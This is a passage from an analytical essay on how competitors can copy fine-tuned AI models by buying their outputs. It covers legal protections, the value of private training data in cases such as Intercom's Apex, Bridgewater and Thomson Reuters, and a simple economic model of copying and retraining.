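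Bulk querying of a model looks similar, because any customer can get any one answer but only a program would collect 16 million. Fraudulent accounts strengthen the owner's case because they involve misrepresentation. Evidence that the copier had developed ways around access restrictions would also strengthen it. According to Just Security, OpenAI made this claim about DeepSeek employees to a congressional committee. A rival that signs up for Apex under its own name and sends 68 questions a day has misrepresented much less, though it may have hidden its purpose.

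The bigger difference is that Apex's answers are new text, and no number of them adds up to Intercom's conversation logs. Each of Compulife's quotes was an entry in its secret database, so anyone who collected enough of them had the database. The comparison with Compulife therefore fits better when an outsider makes a model reproduce its training records, as Barbero and colleagues did with an open model. If a model's behaviour was copied instead, its owner would have to persuade a court that the secret was the decision rules inside the weights, even though the owner sells the results of those rules every day.

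Technical defences such as usage checks, withheld probabilities and hidden reasoning may not stop a copier, but they help to meet the requirement of reasonable measures by showing that the owner was trying to keep something secret.

#### Copyright

Copyright offers the least protection. American law requires a human author, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court held that an AI system can't be one. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt doesn't by itself make someone the author of the result. Most of Apex's replies therefore probably have no copyright owner. Where a reply quotes a help article, the rights belong to the shop that wrote the article. Some providers have also given away any rights they might have. OpenAI's terms, for example, assign its rights in the output to the user, who in a copying case is the copier.

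A rival that trains on text written by people is in a weaker legal position. In 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on material based on Thomson Reuters's summaries of court decisions. Ross appealed. Even when people wrote the text, copyright covers its wording but not the methods or rules it describes, so it wouldn't stop a replica from checking the address before sending a new parcel.

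#### Government action

The US government has treated distillation mainly as part of its competition with China. A June report by CNAS (2026), a security think tank, lists it with chip smuggling and industrial espionage as a way Chinese developers might catch up. In July, Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials had threatened sanctions against Chinese companies. Sanctions might deter Moonshot or Alibaba, but they would not protect Fin from another help-desk company in California that had signed a contract and paid its bill.

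## What copying does to the value of fine-tuning data

If neither technology nor the law reliably stops a paying customer from copying a model like Apex, the owner's loss depends on how much it was earning from the private data and how long those earnings would have lasted. Several companies have published figures on the earnings, but how long they would have lasted is harder to judge, because a rival can catch up without copying anything.

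### What private data buys

*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from the hedge fund Bridgewater, reports one of the clearest gains. Bridgewater wanted a model to do the sorting its analysts do all day, such as deciding whether a news article matters to someone who invests on broad economic trends. Given a plain description of six such tasks, versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini were right about half the time. Instructions from Bridgewater's experts raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best general model, GPT 5.5 according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI*, reached 78.2%. The investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work.

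Bridgewater then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open model, and reached 84.7% accuracy, which is 15.3 mistakes per 100 documents instead of 21.8. Each task cost 13.8 times less. The first attempt had failed because outside contractors mislabelled many of the training documents. So the team trained a model on the contractors' labels and sent its own investors only the documents where the model's answer differed from the contractors' label.

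The extra accuracy came from the investors' judgement, while Bridgewater attributes the lower cost to the model's smaller size. Anyone can download Qwen3-235B, so only the 6.5 points of accuracy are clearly due to the private data. Bridgewater measured the gains itself, and its partner, Thinking Machines Lab, sells Tinker, the training service that the project used. PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT* points out that both companies have a commercial interest in the result.

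Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, trained a model called Thomson on its own legal, tax and news content. The company's technical report, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), compares the model with its base model, Qwen3.5-397B, and with general models from other developers. The next table shows Thomson's legal result beside Bridgewater's and the launch figures for Apex.

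| Specialised model | What the owner measured | Specialised model's score | Best general model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater's model | Accuracy on six financial tasks | 84.7% | 78.2% (GPT 5.5) |
| Thomson | Average over legal tests | 78.4% | 78.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Apex 1.0 | Customer issues resolved without a human | 73.1% | 71.1% (GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5) |

Thomson's model has a negligible lead over the best general model, but training raised its score by 5.1 points from the base model's 73.3%. Chen and colleagues describe the overall improvement as up to seven months of progress by the leading laboratories. The final training run cost under $450,000. The whole project cost about $40 million, most of it spent on reusable research and infrastructure.

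General models didn't know the programming system of C3 AI, a business software company, because it doesn't appear in public training data. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) gives the company's internal results. Models that could look up the documentation passed 11% of C3's coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised the best general models to about 60%, but each answer took around two minutes. C3 set out to close this gap by fine-tuning, and these figures don't measure how much fine-tuning helped.

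By a rough estimate, Apex's lead over GPT-5.4 is worth a little under $3 million a year in revenue. VentureBeat reports that clients pay $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves, and Intercom said Fin resolves almost 2 million a week. That comes to about $100 million a year, in line with the revenue the company gave for Fin. If GPT-5.4 had answered the same conversations and resolved 71.1% of them instead of Apex's 73.1%, revenue would have been about 2.7% lower.

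That estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out clients who chose Fin for its higher rate. One large gaming company's rate rose from 68% to 75% when Apex arrived. The estimate also leaves out running costs, which VentureBeat puts at about a fifth of those of the leading general models. Such savings can be as big as the revenue gain. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a summarising task on which Intercom had been spending $3 million a year before a small fine-tuned model took it over.

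Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, shows how much running costs can matter. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% in the first half of the year as clients used more of the models it rented. The margin turned positive after Harvey launched its own model, based on the open model Kimi K3, and made other changes. A rival could also get much of that saving from Kimi K3, even without private data.

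### Who thinks the data is safe

Lin Qiao, who co-founded Fireworks AI, told Observer that "Data is the moat, because it cannot be copied", using business slang for a lasting advantage. The best case for this view is that every competitor can rent the same general models and download the same open ones, but each company has its own record of what its users wanted and what worked. A competitor that copies this month's model still lacks that record, so it can't train next month's. Some of Fireworks' customers retune their models every week, every day or even every few hours. Fireworks charges companies to tune and run models, so it earns more if they agree with Qiao.

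*Banks Are Building Private Models, But The Model Is Not The Moat*, by Forrester, a research firm that sells advice on such decisions, argues that a model's weights lose value quickly as better base models appear. Forrester thinks the lasting asset is the linked record of what customers did, how the bank responded and what happened next, such as whether a borrower repaid. Thomson Reuters' experience building its own model, Thomson, supports this. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that the company changed its open starting model close to half a dozen times during the project, and that its head of research said the process mattered more than any one model.

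Neither argument deals with a rival who buys answers. John Hultquist of Google said of his earlier example, a model trained on a century of trading secrets, that "Theoretically, you could distill some of that", according to TechBriefly's *Google Gemini targeted by massive distillation attack to clone AI logic* (2026). The worry is that every answer is also a training example, so a company that sells answers sells some of the value of its data with each one, at the price of the service. Google also has an interest here, since it sells access to Gemini and has complained about people copying it.

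Qiao and Hultquist can both be right. A rival that buys answers gets some of what the model learned from the records, but not the records themselves, apart from whatever the model has memorised. How much that matters depends on how much of the learning the rival gets and how soon the owner has something better.

### A simple model of the data's value

Put simply,

value of the data = extra profit per month × months before a rival matches the model

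The figures in this example are invented. Suppose private data earns a support company an extra $200,000 a month, and a rival working alone would need 18 months to catch up. The data is then worth $3.6 million.

Now suppose that the rival copies the model instead. Collecting the answers, training the replica and testing it take three months, and the replica's recovered gain (its share of the improvement that the private data produced) is 60%. If the owner's extra profit shrinks in proportion, the owner earns all of it for three months and 40% of it for the other 15. That is worth as much as nine months at the full rate, or $1.8 million. Copying has halved the value of the data. In general, if copying takes *L* months, the rival would otherwise need *T* months and the recovered gain is *r*, then

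months of full profit = L + (1 − r)(T − L)

The owner can respond by retraining on newer data. Assume for now that each new version makes the old one worthless as a competitor, so that the owner gets its whole lead back and the rival has to start copying again. If the owner retrains every *R* months, and *R* is at least as long as *L*, the owner keeps this share of the full value:

1 − r(1 − L/R)

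The table gives the value the owner keeps over the 18 months, out of $3.6 million.

| Owner retrains | Recovered gain 30% | Recovered gain 60% | Recovered gain 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $2.70 million | $1.80 million | $0.90 million |
| Every 9 months | $2.88 million | $2.16 million | $1.44 million |
| Every 6 months | $3.06 million | $2.52 million | $1.98 million |
| Every 3 months | $3.60 million | $3.60 million | $3.60 million |

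An owner who retrains as fast as the rival can copy loses nothing, however good the copies are. But if each run costs $150,000, retraining every three months means five extra runs, or $750,000. That is easily worth it against a rival who recovers 60% or 90%, and barely worth it against one who recovers 30%.

The assumption that a new version makes the old one worthless favours retraining. A support model's manner and its common rules may hardly change from one year to the next. If only 20% of what a version learned goes out of date by the time the next one arrives, the rival's old copy keeps most of its value. At a recovered gain of 60%, retraining every three months then leaves the owner with $2.16 million, only $360,000 more than never retraining, and the five extra runs would cost $720,000. How quickly the old knowledge goes out of date therefore matters at least as much as how often the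 owner retrains, and the owner has less control over it.

The cheapest direct access to Apex costs a rival $250,000 a year, which is a real price. Training and testing add $150,000, so a first copy costs $400,000. Suppose that half of what the owner loses becomes the rival's profit and the other half goes to customers through lower prices. With a recovered gain of 60% and an owner who never retrains, the rival makes $900,000 before costs, so copying is worthwhile. If the owner regains its lead every six months, the rival makes $540,000 before costs but needs three copies and two years of access, which cost $950,000. The rival would then do better not to copy, and the owner would lose nothing to copying.

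Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, analyse a similar contest more formally. A leading firm sells a model of fixed quality, and a competitor buys *n* tokens of its output at the market price to train a cheaper one. The quality of the copy is

quality = q_max − k / nᵗ

where *q_max* is a ceiling below the leader's quality, *k* measures how inefficient the training is, and *t* lies between 0 and 1. With *t* at 0.5, the competitor has to buy four times as many tokens to halve its remaining distance from the ceiling. Customers differ in how much they care about quality. Those who care most stay with the leader, and others move to the copy because it is cheaper.

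They also find that when customers' concern for quality is spread evenly, raising the leader's price from a low level makes the competitor copy more, up to a threshold, and raising it further makes the competitor copy less. When that price is low, the competitor can't undercut it by much, so it needs a good copy. Once the price is high, a mediocre copy can win customers simply by being cheap. A high price therefore discourages copying without necessarily protecting the owner's sales.

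Their leader, though, charges everyone the same price per token. Fin charges shops for each resolved conversation and sells direct access under separate contracts, so it can charge a high price to people who might train on its answers without raising the price for shops.

Sen and colleagues also look at two remedies. If the leader can detect copying, a large enough finite penalty always stops it, but without the competitor the leader can charge monopoly prices and customers lose. If the leader can't detect copying, it can distil its own model into a cheaper one and compete with the copy directly. This works only if the leader can release the cheaper model economically, but it leaves customers with more choice.

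The analysis assumes that a copy can never beat the original, which is reasonable for a competitor that has only the answers. But a rival help-desk company with its own customers and record of solved problems could start from a replica of Apex and improve on it, using the answers as a cheap way to skip the early stages of development.

### What the answers don't contain

Apex's answers don't show whether they worked, which is what Intercom used as the reward in training. A copier that sees a polite message about a late parcel can't tell whether the customer came back an hour later, still angry. It can train a student model to write the same message, but it needs outcomes from its own customers to make the student better than Apex through reinforcement learning.

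Nor do the answers come with a test set large enough to show small improvements. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution* reports that Intercom can detect differences in resolution rate as small as a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose that two versions of a model each handle *n* conversations and resolve about 70% of them. The standard error of the difference between their rates is

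√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

Each version needs about 1.7 million conversations for a difference of 0.1 points to be twice the standard error. Fin handles over 2 million a week, so the whole test would take less than two weeks. A rival with 10,000 conversations for each version couldn't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 1.3 points, and Apex's lead over GPT-5.4 at launch was 2 points. Such a rival could make a replica and not know whether it was slightly better or slightly worse than Apex.

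A replica also lacks whatever the owner's system looks up when it answers a question. Thomson Reuters tested its own model, Thomson, and several general models with search access to the company's content. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) reports that the four models scored between 0.81 and 0.91, and Thomson scored 0.89, so at least one general model did better with the same content. In a later test, described in LawNext's account of the launch, Thomson was roughly level with GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 when it could search only the web, and beat both when all three could search the company's content. On either test, much of what a lawyer pays for is that content, and someone who copied Thomson's answers would still have to license it or do without.

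The same is true of much of Fin. Fergal Reid, who leads Intercom's AI research, said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that improvements in the general models Fin used before Apex had added only a few percentage points to its resolution rate. VentureBeat reports that the rate rose from 23% at launch to an average of 67%, so most of the rise probably came from the retrieval, instructions and checks around the model.

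A copier also has to find its own customers. Salesforce agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, but ITPro notes that the deal also covers an AI team and a base of 30,000 client companies. The price therefore doesn't show what the conversation logs alone are worth, or what a perfect copy of Apex would be worth. The clients also send Fin new conversations every day, which a rival with a perfect copy but no clients would lack when training its next version.

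### Which data keeps its value

Rules that show in a model's ordinary answers, such as asking for the order number before discussing a late parcel, are the easiest to copy. Intercom may have needed millions of conversations and careful measurement to learn that asking for the number first works best, but a copier can pick up the rule from the model's public answers without repeating that work.

In Bridgewater's project, the investors couldn't put their judgement into words, and even their best written instructions left the general models below 80%. That makes the judgement hard to copy by writing it down, but someone who could query the finished model wouldn't need the investors to explain anything. Each answer is a label for what they would think of a document, so a rival could feed in 25,000 public news articles and get 25,000 labels to train on, most of them right. Bridgewater is protected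 because it uses the model for its own work and doesn't sell the answers.

Data about rare cases keeps its value better, because a copier's prompts usually miss them. But a rule that applies to one conversation in 100,000 adds almost nothing to an average resolution rate, and so little to the monthly profit in the model above. Such a rule is worth protecting only where a single mistake could do serious harm, as it might in medicine or fraud, or in a reply to someone whose husband has just died.

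Data about changing conditions keeps its value for a different reason. Someone who copies everything the current model does can still fall behind when a courier goes bankrupt or a new scam starts. In the value model, this is the case where each new version makes the old one nearly worthless. PYMNTS notes that Bridgewater's researchers left open whether their accuracy would last as company filings and central banks' language change. Such changes help an owner who keeps collecting fresh labels, because they also make a rival's copy out of date.

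Measured outcomes are probably the fine-tuning data that best keeps its value after a model is copied, because they never appear in the model's answers and they make the next version better. For example, a rival might learn from a bank's model which loan applicants the bank accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. Only the bank's repayment records show which decisions were mistakes, and a rival who wants that knowledge has to lend money and wait.

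Thomson Reuters says it has trained Thomson on less than 10% of its content. Nobody can distil the rest from Thomson's answers, although the company will expose some of that content's value when it trains a model on it and sells the result.

### When general models catch up

Copying costs the owner less when general models improve faster, because a rival may not need to copy. In the example, suppose that a new open model closes the gap after nine months instead of 18. The data is then worth $1.8 million if nobody copies the model. A copy with a recovered gain of 60% reduces that to $1.08 million, so copying costs the owner $720,000, compared with $1.8 million when the lead would have lasted 18 months.

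Thomson's own results show how fast that can happen. GLM-5.2, an open general model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, came out in June, two months before Thomson's launch. It scored 78.1% on the same legal average, which is 94% of the way from the score of Thomson's base model to Thomson's own. A competitor could have downloaded it and nearly matched Thomson on that measure without using any of Westlaw or querying Thomson. The average hides some real differences, such as in processing legal documents, where Thomson scored 79.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 76.5%.

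Salesforce had a similar experience with Koa, a model it trained for sales and customer service on invented business data based on its 27 years in the field. *Salesforce packs 27 years of CRM into Koa* (Goldstuck, 2026) reports that Koa scored 0.86 on Salesforce's own test, compared with 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for GPT-5.5. An owner in this position has no accuracy advantage to lose to copying, since rivals can already rent a more accurate model. Koa's value to Salesforce has to come from lower costs and control of the model and its customers' data.

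Competitors with their own data can also catch up without copying. When Intercom launched Apex in March, McCabe thought it had at least a year's head start on other support companies. By September Decagon, one of the rivals he named, was sending 80% of customer queries to its own models, according to Constantin. This suggests that the head start was shorter than McCabe expected, though it doesn't show that Decagon's models are as good as Apex.

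An owner can use better general models too, by training a newer base model on the same private data. Thomson Reuters does this, and C3 AI has been through five generations of it, according to Lorica. The data stays useful only if the new base can still learn something from it. A base model that can already calm an angry customer gains less from a million examples of doing so.

On some tasks, general progress doesn't seem to help much. Bridgewater found that GPT 5.4 cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 on its tasks and was only marginally more accurate. The likely reason is that the right answer depends on what Bridgewater's investors care about, which a model can't work out from public text, however capable it is. Better general models keep closing the gap with specialised ones in legal work and customer support, where a competent person can be right without knowing the employer's habits. People outside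 Bridgewater can't know what interests its investors without being told, but they would learn a little from each answer its model gave.
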